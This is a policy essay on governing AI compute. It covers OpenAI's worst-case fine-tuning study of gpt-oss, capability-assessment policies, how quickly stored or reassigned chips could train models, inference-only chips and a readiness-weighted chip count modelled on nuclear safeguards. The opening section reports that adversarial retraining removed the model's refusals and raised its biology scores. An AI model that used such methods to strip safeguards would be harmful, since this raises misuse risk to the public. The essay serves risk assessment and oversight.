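Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could not have built the model from scratch but had expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, that budget would buy between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, at least ten times the cap on post-training in the MIRI draft agreement.

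The comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which are open, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the further training raised scores substantially. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open models, but on OpenAI's own tests it beat o3 only once, by a single point. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points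 better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The same approach achieved little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, and its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. They estimated it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

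OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that result because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a determined attacker might do better, including more specialised data and better software around the model. They did not retrain the other open models, so their comparison gives little indication of how much retraining could improve those models.

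The small gain in cybersecurity may reflect how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had already done on gpt-oss. Because of that earlier training, Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements. A model stored right after its first large training run probably has more left to gain than a finished model with the same total training compute.

### Models built to resist further training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not limit what others can turn it into. The retrained gpt-oss refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Ansari likewise concludes that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, although controls on the platform that runs it can survive.

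Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data could work better, because an attacker would then have to teach the model what it never learned. *Deep ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), cited by Wallace and colleagues, claims in its title that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open models.

The gpt-oss study is only a weak test of this idea. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. But once neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the data. This could mean that the reduction was too mild to matter. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might gain little by simply training gpt-oss on more biology. They expect developers will need new methods to prevent users from training open models for particular harmful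 tasks.

In a count weighted by readiness, a model that resists further training should count for less only if it would still resist at the amount of compute being considered. A government with 100,000 chips may be able to overcome a safeguard that stops a hobbyist.

### How developers have allowed for later gains

AI companies face the same problem when they test their own models, since a model that passes a safety test may become more capable a few months later. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that developers act before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and treated a warning level as reached once the model passed half of the tasks.

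The same policy required Anthropic to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional training compute. It also required a test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the triggers to a fourfold increase in effective compute, now excluding post-training, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which quotes the original rule, criticises the change as a weakening.

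*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from first training runs grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold once later improvements are included. At these rates, later improvements would add a factor of about 3 a year, or about 1.7 between six-monthly assessments, and a fourfold increase from first runs would take around seven months. These are averages, and gains can come in jumps. Reasoning training added a factor of about 10 on some tests, and six-monthly assessments could have missed such a jump for months.

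Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once had a chapter on capability assessment, with preliminary and comprehensive tests. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has since replaced it with a chapter on Risk Reports, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure. According to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the reports appear every three to six months and describe a model's capabilities, possible threats and countermeasures. AINews also reports that Anthropic had found it increasingly hard, under earlier versions of the policy, to determine when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The research organisation GovAI, in its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

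Regular reports suit a company that already knows its own plans, but a treaty partner would also need to know what a rival could achieve between reports if it broke the agreement.

### Assigning a reachable capability

A regulator can rate a stored model by its reachable capability, meaning the best result a skilled team could achieve with it in one field, given a stated amount of compute and time. The gpt-oss study shows that this can be tested, at least for one model in two fields. The test gives a lower bound, because another team may have better data or methods. A regulator can add a safety buffer to allow for this, but no study yet shows how large it should be.

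The stated time has to cover preparation as well as training. Davidson and colleagues describe a project in which fine-tuning used about 0.001% of the original compute, but people first had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning. At five seconds each, that would take over 1,100 hours. A party that has already collected its data can start much sooner, so a stockpile of specialised data can shorten the delay as much as a stockpile of chips.

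No single figure works for every field. The training on cleaned scientific papers was worth a factor of about 5 on school-level maths problems and over 67 on harder ones, with the same model, data and compute. An average across fields would hide the gains that a rule on biological weapons or hacking is meant to catch. A regulator therefore needs a separate figure for each restricted field, along with the compute, time and inference per answer behind each figure.

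Each figure also needs a date, because new training methods can make it outdated. An assessor who tested GPT-4o before o1 appeared would have had no reason to include reasoning training. A gain measured on a small model may also be a poor guide to the gain on a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes techniques that help models of all sizes from those whose benefit depends on the scale of compute.

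Researchers disagree widely about how fast training methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 to 4 each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the factor at about 60. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong objects that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that test questions leak into training data. The author accepts both as important limitations. The estimates also concern training new models, so they are only a rough guide to how fast a stored model's potential grows. If that potential grew at the same rate, a twofold safety buffer would last about eight months at a factor of 3 a year and about two months at a factor of 60.

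## How quickly idle, stored and reassigned chips can be put to use

Chips that already serve users have power, cooling and a network, so their owner may be able to switch them to training within days. Stored chips first need a building with enough power. If one is ready, Nvidia says installation now takes about six months, and it claims that its next systems will need only two weeks. If no such building is ready, constructing one can take years.

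### From a boxed chip to a training run

Technicians mount chips in trays, slide the trays into racks, and connect the racks to power, cooling and each other. They then install software, test the hardware and launch the training run.

Assembling the trays is becoming much faster. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays. Nvidia says that a design without internal cables cuts the assembly of a tray from nearly two hours to five minutes. For 100,000 GPUs, or about 25,000 trays, this would reduce the work from almost 50,000 hours to about 2,100. A hundred technicians working eight-hour days would finish in under three days instead of about two months.

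Stockpiled processors and memory take longer to put to use than finished racks because a factory must first join each processor and its high-bandwidth memory in a single package. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this work and has no rival of comparable scale or yield. A country with stored processors but no access to packaging can't quickly turn them into working AI chips.

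Power and cooling are harder to speed up. A Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while an air-cooled rack from the H100's generation drew about 40 kilowatts, according to AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*. At those figures, 100,000 of the new GPUs need 260 to 320 megawatts for the racks alone. A hall built for the older racks would need new electrical equipment and liquid cooling to house the new ones. Stockpiled H100s may therefore be quicker to bring into use than stockpiled newer chips, though each H100 does less work.

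Estimates of construction time vary widely, partly because they count from different starting points. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia launches new AI data center system to cut setup time* puts a traditional data centre at months or even years. The chip company Positron AI claims that a modular site can go from "land and power" to its first output in 90 to 120 days (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). That count excludes the time needed to secure the land and electricity, which may be the slowest part. The claim also concerns low-power servers for inference, so it is weak evidence of how long a large training cluster would take.

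The best available figures for the remaining steps come from an October 2026 Nvidia press release on DSX POD, a design in which partner companies build a complete section of a data centre inside a shipping container. Nvidia says this cuts deployment time at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. The partners install the computing equipment, cabling and liquid cooling at the factory and test everything before shipment. Infobae's *Nvidia reduce de seis meses a 14 días el tiempo de instalación* (2026) adds that each container holds 504 GPUs in seven racks and weighs about 28 tonnes, so a lorry can carry it on ordinary roads. On site, workers only have to position the container, connect it to its neighbours and run a final burn-in test, which puts the hardware under load to expose faulty parts.

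No customer has yet shown that installation in 14 days is achievable, because deliveries start in early 2027. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* points out that the figure depends on the site already having enough power, cooling and networking. Nvidia gives only a total, without separate times for networking, software and testing. After installation, engineers still need time to load the data, check that thousands of chips work together and fix whatever fails before a training run can start.

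Some of these steps can run in parallel. A factory can assemble and test the equipment while builders prepare the site, so only the slower of the two adds to the delay. As a simplified illustration:

readiness delay = the longer of (site preparation, equipment assembly) + installation and testing + launch

Suppose a site needs eight months to get its power connection, the equipment needs two months of assembly, installation takes 14 days and the launch takes a week. The readiness delay is then about eight and a half months. Doing the assembly in a day would not shorten the delay, because assembly can happen while the site waits for power. Having power from the start would cut it to less than three months. In most cases, the delay probably depends on the site and its electricity, and on assembly and installation once those are ready.

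A hundred thousand GPUs would fill 199 containers, and the owner could start using the first ones while crews connect the rest. If one container takes 14 days to install, installing all 199 in the same time would require enough crews, cranes and power to do them all at once.

### Switching chips from users to training

Many of the chips that serve users can also train models. Nvidia describes the NVL72 rack as built for initial training, post-training and inference. An operator could reassign such racks without any construction by stopping or moving the service, loading the training software and data, testing the connections and launching the run. If the racks already share a fast network, a delay of hours to two weeks seems plausible, but this is an illustrative estimate that isn't based on direct measurements.

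The network matters because training a large model requires far more communication between chips than inference does. For inference, an operator usually runs many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. The chips within a group exchange a lot of data, but the groups hardly need to communicate because they serve different users. In training, each group processes different data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups must then combine their results, typically after every step, so that they all continue with the same model.

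Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so the changes from one training step amount to 2 terabytes. Sending them between two sites takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, the speed named in Executive Order 14110. If the chips compute each step in 20 seconds and wait during the transfer, they are idle almost 90% of the time. Inference would work well over the same link, because a thousand-word answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Inside an NVL72 rack, each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second, nearly 300 times the speed of that link.

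Reinforcement learning narrows the difference because much of the work is inference. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and then the training software adjusts the weights. If the two sites in the hypothetical case spend half an hour producing attempts before each exchange of new weights, the 160-second transfer takes about 8% of the time. The chips that compute the adjustments still need fast connections, but they can be a minority. If producing attempts took 80% of the compute, four chips in five could sit at separate sites with slow links. A fleet badly suited to a large first training run could still be useful for improving a stored model.

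This weakens rules that separate training chips from inference chips by how their owners use or connect them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being reliable as fine-tuning and longer inference become more powerful.

Moving chips from inference to training also reduces the service an operator can offer its users. Positron AI estimates that inference makes up two-thirds of AI workloads. Suppose a company splits 100,000 H100s in that proportion and wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the third of its chips already used for training would need about 88 days. If the company also moves half of its inference chips, the run takes 44 days, and users have half the usual capacity throughout. If it moves all of them, the run takes 29 days, and the service shuts down for that time. Customers would notice either choice, and many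 might leave.

Further training of a stored model can disrupt much less service. Adding 1% to the training compute of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model would take the whole fleet about six hours, or a quarter of the chips about a day. An operator might have a quarter of its chips spare when demand is low. The prospect of lost service therefore discourages large new training runs far more than it discourages the small runs that can make an adaptable model dangerous.

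AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside users. The group regards this as a stopgap. It would stop training while companies complied, but the chips would stay powered and networked and could return to training soon after the rule ended.

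### Evidence on real stockpiles

Public figures on AI chips mostly record sales and owners. They seldom distinguish between chips that a buyer has ordered, received, installed and switched on. Koopmanschap and Barten show this gap most clearly, using data from Epoch AI. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It traced only 15%, or about 3 million, to the buildings that house them.

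Many of the other 17 million chips are probably in use in smaller or less visible data centres rather than in storage, since Epoch AI looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources. But the figures are also consistent with a large stockpile. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

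In the United States, places to put chips appear to be in short supply. Hindustan Times reports that builders face delays in readying their facilities and that power remains scarce. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, describes how SambaNova Systems profits from the long wait for new AI data centres by selling air-cooled inference racks that fit into existing telecommunications sites and shared data centres. Both Nvidia and SambaNova sell products as a remedy, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. Such delays can leave delivered chips without power, but they don't show how many chips are waiting or for how long.

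In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* cited an estimate that US policy would let Chinese entities buy just under a million H200s, Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100. That is one of the larger published numbers for China, and more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The Institute called the delivery schedule uncertain because it depended partly on how much packaging capacity Nvidia had booked. Permission to buy is also only the first of several stages, and buyers may never use all of it.

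Delivered H200s would also need electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so a million H200s would need roughly 1,000 megawatts. If a country had only half that power available, half of the chips it owned would have to wait.

A running data centre can also have unused capacity. A count of owned or installed chips is the same whether a Chinese operator has work for a fifth of its chips or for all of them. The idle chips would have a very short readiness delay because they already have power, cooling and a network. For a limit based on readiness, an underused data centre therefore matters more than a warehouse with the same number of chips. Stored processors and memory matter less than either until a factory has packaged them.

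An international agreement could create a stockpile. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast AI progress once the agreement ends. In the study's own model, compute keeps growing while a laboratory pauses, so it can catch up afterwards. The danger depends on how soon the unused chips could be used for training, which is a reason to design systems that cannot return to training quickly.

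### Slower cabling

One design connects groups of chips with slow links. The chips can still serve users, but a large first training run is very inefficient until someone replaces the links. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives).

The time this adds depends on what enforces the limit. If the fast cables are in place and only a software setting restricts them, the owner may need only hours to remove it. Missing cables and switches take longer to install. Each DSX POD container uses about 17 kilometres of cable to connect its seven racks, according to TechRadar, so 199 containers would use nearly 3,400 kilometres. Ordering and installing this much cable could take weeks or months, though no direct evidence supports that estimate. The delay would be shorter if the owner already had the parts in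 stock.

Slow links do less to prevent reinforcement learning, as the hypothetical two-site case shows. They also become less effective as researchers find ways to train models across distant sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI.

### Inference-only chips and the hardwired pause

A more durable approach is to make chips that can't practically train new models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus and, with a third Berkeley professor, argued for it in the Indian newspaper Mint.

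Under the plan, chip makers would switch from making training-capable chips to inference-only chips. The new chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations needed for training. Designers could also make them accept only models that had passed safety standards. Once enough of the new chips were available, governments would phase out the old ones so nobody could use them to restart the race. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work openly.

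The plan relies on few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it depends on one German company for the mirrors. Fithian argues that a handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. China has tried to build a complete supply chain, but he thinks it is still far from succeeding.

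Existing chips would be the main problem in the first years. Governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them and check that they were not training new models. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to help, because companies lose large tax savings if they do not declare equipment this expensive. He also argues that cheating would have to be on an enormous scale to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A government that wanted to train a more advanced model would have to hide at least that many chips while pretending that they served customers.

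The researchers assume that the United States and China both want a pause if each can confirm that the other is complying. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. The Mint article acknowledges that countries might abandon the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that the companies that own today's best models could become privileged monopolists.

A chip sold for inference may also be able to train models, though less efficiently, because both tasks consist largely of the same kind of multiplication. The head of the chip company Rebellions says that the two tasks "need different physics" (Athow and Hale, 2026, *‘Those two jobs need different physics’*), and Nvidia now sells Groq 3 LPX racks dedicated to fast inference. But makers specialise these products for speed and cost, and have no commercial reason to guarantee that nobody can train on them.

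The researchers answer that an inference-only chip must restrict training by design. Holliday says that even with many such chips, nobody could efficiently train a successor to today's best models. The strictest version has the architecture and weights of one approved model permanently built in, which leaves no weights to adjust. Chips of this strictest kind already exist, but few customers want them while better models appear every few months. According to the Mint article, a pause should make them more attractive.

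This is a good answer for chips with permanent weights but a weaker one for programmable chips, because "cannot practically train" means only that they would be too inefficient to train a frontier model. Suppose an inference-only chip could train at 1% of an H100's speed. A hundred thousand of them would equal 1,000 H100s, which would take years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP but only about three days to reach the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose. Unless they accepted only approved models, programmable inference chips could also generate the attempts for reinforcement learning while a few ordinary chips updated the model's weights. A regulator would have to test each design for the specific kind of training it wants to prevent.

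The ten-year duration is also uncertain because, according to the Mint article, it depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need about 1.7 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could deliver in roughly three days. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, a few hidden or forgotten H100s could matter far more in the tenth year than in the first.

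Inference-only chips also don't prevent the use of dangerous models that already exist, unless the chips block those models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once such models exist, governance would have to focus on inference, and measures against training would matter less.

### Readiness delays compared

The table gives a readiness delay for each state, measured from the decision to train until the run starts. Estimates marked "illustrative" are not based on direct evidence.

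| State of the capacity | Readiness delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted or ordered, not delivered | Months to more than a year | Illustrative; the Institute for Security and Technology calls delivery times uncertain |
| Loose processors or memory | Months with access to packaging, years without | Illustrative |
| Delivered, with no suitable building | Three months to several years | Lower end from Positron AI's claim for inference sites with land and power; upper end illustrative, as Hindustan Times gives only "months or even years" |
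| Delivered, with a prepared site | Two weeks to six months, plus launch | Nvidia's claims; no customer has yet shown the lower end |
| Installed but switched off or idle, with fast links | Hours to two weeks | Illustrative |
| Serving users, with fast links | Hours to two weeks | Illustrative |
| Serving users, with slow links | Days to two weeks for reinforcement learning with some well-connected chips; weeks to months for a large first run | Illustrative |
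| Inference-only, programmable | Days to weeks for small runs, if the design allows any training; years for a frontier model, while the owner obtains other chips | Illustrative |
| Inference-only, with permanent weights | Cannot train; years to obtain other chips during a production halt | Illustrative |

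## Defining a readiness-weighted count

A readiness-weighted count is a total in which each unit of capacity counts for less the longer it would take to be ready for use. No law or published proposal seems to define one for AI chips. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a country's uranium or plutonium may be anywhere from a week to a year away from use in a bomb. They have a weighted unit and a table of delays, but they don't combine the two.

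### How nuclear safeguards weight material

The weighted unit is the effective kilogram, which the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) defines in its Safeguards Glossary. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Uranium is easier to turn into a bomb the more of the isotope uranium-235 it contains. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and enrichment raises that share. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

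effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A thousand kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5 effective kilograms. The same weight counts as 40 at 20% and as 810 at 90%. The US Department of Energy's *Effective Kilogram* gives the example of 10 kilograms at 3%, which counts as 0.009. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium between 0.5% and 1% has a fixed multiplier of 0.0001. The formula gives the same multiplier at exactly 1%, so the count does not jump there.

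Multiplying the uranium's weight by its enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235. Multiplying by the enrichment again reduces that figure more for more diluted material. Fifty kilograms of uranium-235 counts as 2.5 effective kilograms in 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%, and as 10 in 250 kilograms enriched to 20%. The unit measures how close the material is to a usable composition. It does not estimate how long enrichment would take, although more diluted uranium takes longer.

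The IAEA treats time separately, through conversion times, which are how long a country would need to turn material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency also sets a significant quantity for each material, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 |
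| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | The same |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | The same |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Under the agency's inspection criteria, the significant quantity determines how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect, and the conversion time determines how soon they must detect it. Low-enriched uranium takes longer to convert than plutonium, so inspectors have more time to notice that some is missing, but it is not counted as a smaller stock of plutonium.

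Conversion times assume that a country breaking the rules already has every facility it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. An older text from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also assumes that the diversion is part of a plan chosen for its high chance of success and low risk of discovery before the first bomb is finished.

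Fixed categories can badly undercount material near a boundary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the example of 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, the dividing line between low and high enrichment. It contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity by the standard for low-enriched uranium. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms at 93.5%, or three significant quantities by the standard for highly enriched uranium. Counting chips in a few broad readiness categories would have the same weakness, which is a reason to use a continuous weight.

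### Where chips differ from uranium

A chip's readiness delay depends mostly on things outside the chip, such as whether its owner has a building with enough power. An inspector therefore can't determine the delay by examining the chip alone, the way they can measure uranium enrichment from a sample. One H100 may be a week from use while an identical one is two years away. Completing a data centre can make the second as ready as the first without any change to the chip.

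If a chip count were based on the IAEA's assumption that every facility already exists, most of these differences would disappear. The assumption is sensible for nuclear material because a country might be able to hide the facilities it needs to shape a few kilograms of metal. Large data centres are much harder to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A chip count could therefore be based on the actual state of large sites and keep the IAEA's worst-case assumption for small ones.

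Chips also keep working, whereas a bomb uses up its material. A country with two significant quantities of plutonium might make two bombs, but it would not finish the first any sooner. A country with twice as many chips can finish the same training run in about half the time, if the chips work well together. A count of chips therefore has to reflect how long each chip can run before a deadline.

### A formula for chips

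The horizon is the period over which a count measures what capacity could deliver. The formula below is an illustration, not taken from any law or published proposal, and the chip stocks in the examples are invented.

Suppose the horizon is 180 days and a stored chip takes 120 days to bring into use. The chip can work for the remaining 60 days, a third of the horizon, so it does a third as much work as a chip that starts immediately. It should count as one third of a chip. A chip whose delay is as long as the horizon or longer does no work in that time and counts as zero. For a party with several groups of chips, where each group has a capacity c in H100-equivalents and a readiness delay d, the count for a horizon H is:

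R(H) = sum of c × max(0, 1 − d/H)

The expression 1 − d/H is the share of the horizon in which the chips can work, and the maximum stops it from becoming negative. R(H) is the number of H100s that would do the same amount of work by the end of the horizon if they all started on the first day. The total work is:

work delivered = utilisation × H × R(H)

To get the result in FLOP, one expresses H in seconds and multiplies by the H100's peak speed.

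The weight in the formula above follows from arithmetic and involves no opinion about how dangerous a stored chip is. Negotiators choose only the horizon. A regulator could instead discount delayed chips by a fixed percentage a year, as economists often do with future income, but the total would then no longer correspond to an amount of training.

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents that serve users and could switch to training in 7 days, and another 50,000 in storage that could start training in 120 days.

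| Horizon | Running chips count as | Stored chips count as | R(H) | Work at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 92,200 | 0 | 92,200 | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 180 days | 96,100 | 16,700 | 112,800 | 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 360 days | 98,100 | 33,300 | 131,400 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The country owns 150,000 H100-equivalents throughout. At 90 days the stockpile adds nothing, and at 360 days each stored chip counts as two thirds.

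### Why no single discount works

How much a stored chip contributes depends on the size of the training run, so a simpler rule that counts every stored chip at a fixed rate, such as one half, would be correct for some runs and badly wrong for others. At 40% utilisation, the country in the example needs about 36 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, with or without the stockpile, because the run ends long before the stored chips are ready. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 300 days without the stockpile and 240 days with it.

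The last column of the next table gives the fixed rate that would predict the correct finishing time if the stockpile were counted as a smaller number of chips with the same 7-day delay as the rest.

| Size of the run | Time without the stockpile | Time with the stockpile | Correct fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 36 days | 36 days | 0% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 153 days | 142 days | 16% |
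| 10^27 FLOP | 300 days | 240 days | 51% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8.0 years | 5.5 years | 94% |

A rate of one half happens to fit a run of 10^27 FLOP. It would give the country a finishing time of 30 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is six days too early, and about six and a half years for 10^28 FLOP, which is a year too late. The stockpile matters only for runs larger than about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the most that the running chips can complete in the first 120 days.

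Existing rules take the two extremes: limits on running chips leave out the stockpile, which is right for a short horizon, while limits on chips owned count it in full, which is approximately right for a very long one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further and treats even broken and surplus chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. The agreement is meant to last for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. Over 20 years, a delay of 120 days reduces a chip's weight by less than 2%, so a full count suits the draft's aim of limiting what anyone can build while the agreement lasts. A full count is much less informative about what a country could do in the first few months after breaking the agreement.

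The right horizon depends on how long other countries would have to respond to a breach, and that time may change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which this response window shrinks from 12 months to less than six over two years because compute keeps growing. If the horizon followed the window, the stored chips' weight would fall from 67% to 31%, even though nobody had moved them. The lower count would not mean the country had become less dangerous, since its rivals would also have less time to react.

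*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claims that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. One reason to expect this is that they soon stop being state of the art. In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months, so a stockpile half the size of the running fleet would be only an eighth of the fleet's size a year later. The stored chips would still be as fast as before and could contribute as much to a run of fixed size. The count is therefore better suited to judging whether a party could reach a fixed level of compute than whether it could win a race against others who keep buying chips.

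### Shared power and other bottlenecks

The formula can overcount when groups of chips depend on the same building, power supply or technicians, because it assumes that each group can start without affecting the others. Suppose a country has two stockpiles of 50,000 H100-equivalents each and one empty hall with 50 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rate of 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts, so the hall can run 50,000. Either stockpile could be running there in 30 days. For a horizon of 180 days, the formula counts each stockpile as about 41,700, for a total of 83,300. But the hall has room for only one, so the correct figure is 41,700.

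A more general version starts from what the whole country could run at once. If C(t) is the capacity in operation on day t, under the schedule that would deliver the most work by the end of the horizon, then:

R(H) = average of C(t) from day 0 to day H

This method gives the same answer as the simple formula when stockpiles share no resources, and otherwise counts only chips that could run together. However, an assessor can no longer add up the declarations from each warehouse. Someone has to work out the best schedule for the whole country, which requires information about substations, cooling equipment and construction as well as chips.

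Shared power also lets a party replace old chips with newer ones from storage. If the stored chips do twice as much work per kilowatt, the swap could double the hall's capacity without any new power. A simple sum would count both the new chips and the old ones they replaced. The average of C(t) would count only the chips in operation, and would also account for the work lost during the swap.

An assessor could start with a rough upper limit, which is the number of chips available or the number the power supply could support, whichever is smaller. In the first example, suppose the country will have only 20 megawatts of additional power when the stored chips become ready. It could then run only 20,000 of the 50,000 stored chips, and R(180) would be about 102,800 instead of 112,800.

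### Uncertain delays

Few people know the exact delay for a particular stockpile, and even its owner may not. If the 50,000 stored chips were at a prepared site, then going by Nvidia's claims, the delay could be anywhere from 14 days to about 180. Over a horizon of 180 days, the stored chips would count as about 46,100 with the shortest delay and zero with the longest. R(180) would lie between 96,100 and 142,200, a range almost as large as the stockpile.

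Using the average delay makes the count too low in some cases. Suppose the stored chips have an even chance of being ready in 60 days or in 180. The average is 120 days, so at a horizon of 90 days the formula counts them as zero. But if they are ready on day 60, they can work for a third of the horizon and count as about 16,700 chips. The expected count is half of this, about 8,300. In general, the count should be calculated for each possible delay and the results then averaged.

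The same calculation applies when a stockpile goes into service in batches over several months, but each batch should enter the formula separately, with its own delay. Otherwise the count leaves out the first batches at short horizons, when they matter most.

An expected value may still be the wrong basis for a security agreement. If the whole stockpile is waiting on one delayed power connection, either all the chips are ready early or none are, and an average of 8,300 matches neither outcome. A negotiator who wants protection against the worst case could follow the IAEA and use the shortest plausible delay. This would greatly overstate the danger some parties pose, and they would reasonably object. Publishing both figures would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from the delays and how much from the number of chips.

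The count also still has a hard cut-off at the horizon. With a 90-day horizon, a million chips that are 91 days from use count as zero. Reporting R(H) for several horizons, such as 90, 180 and 360 days, reveals such a stockpile, which counts as about 494,000 chips at 180 days.

### Chips that differ in more than speed

H100-equivalents measure only speed, but training also depends on memory and on connections between chips. Scher and colleagues include all three in their definition of a cluster that requires monitoring. A group of chips is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or total memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between their host machines.

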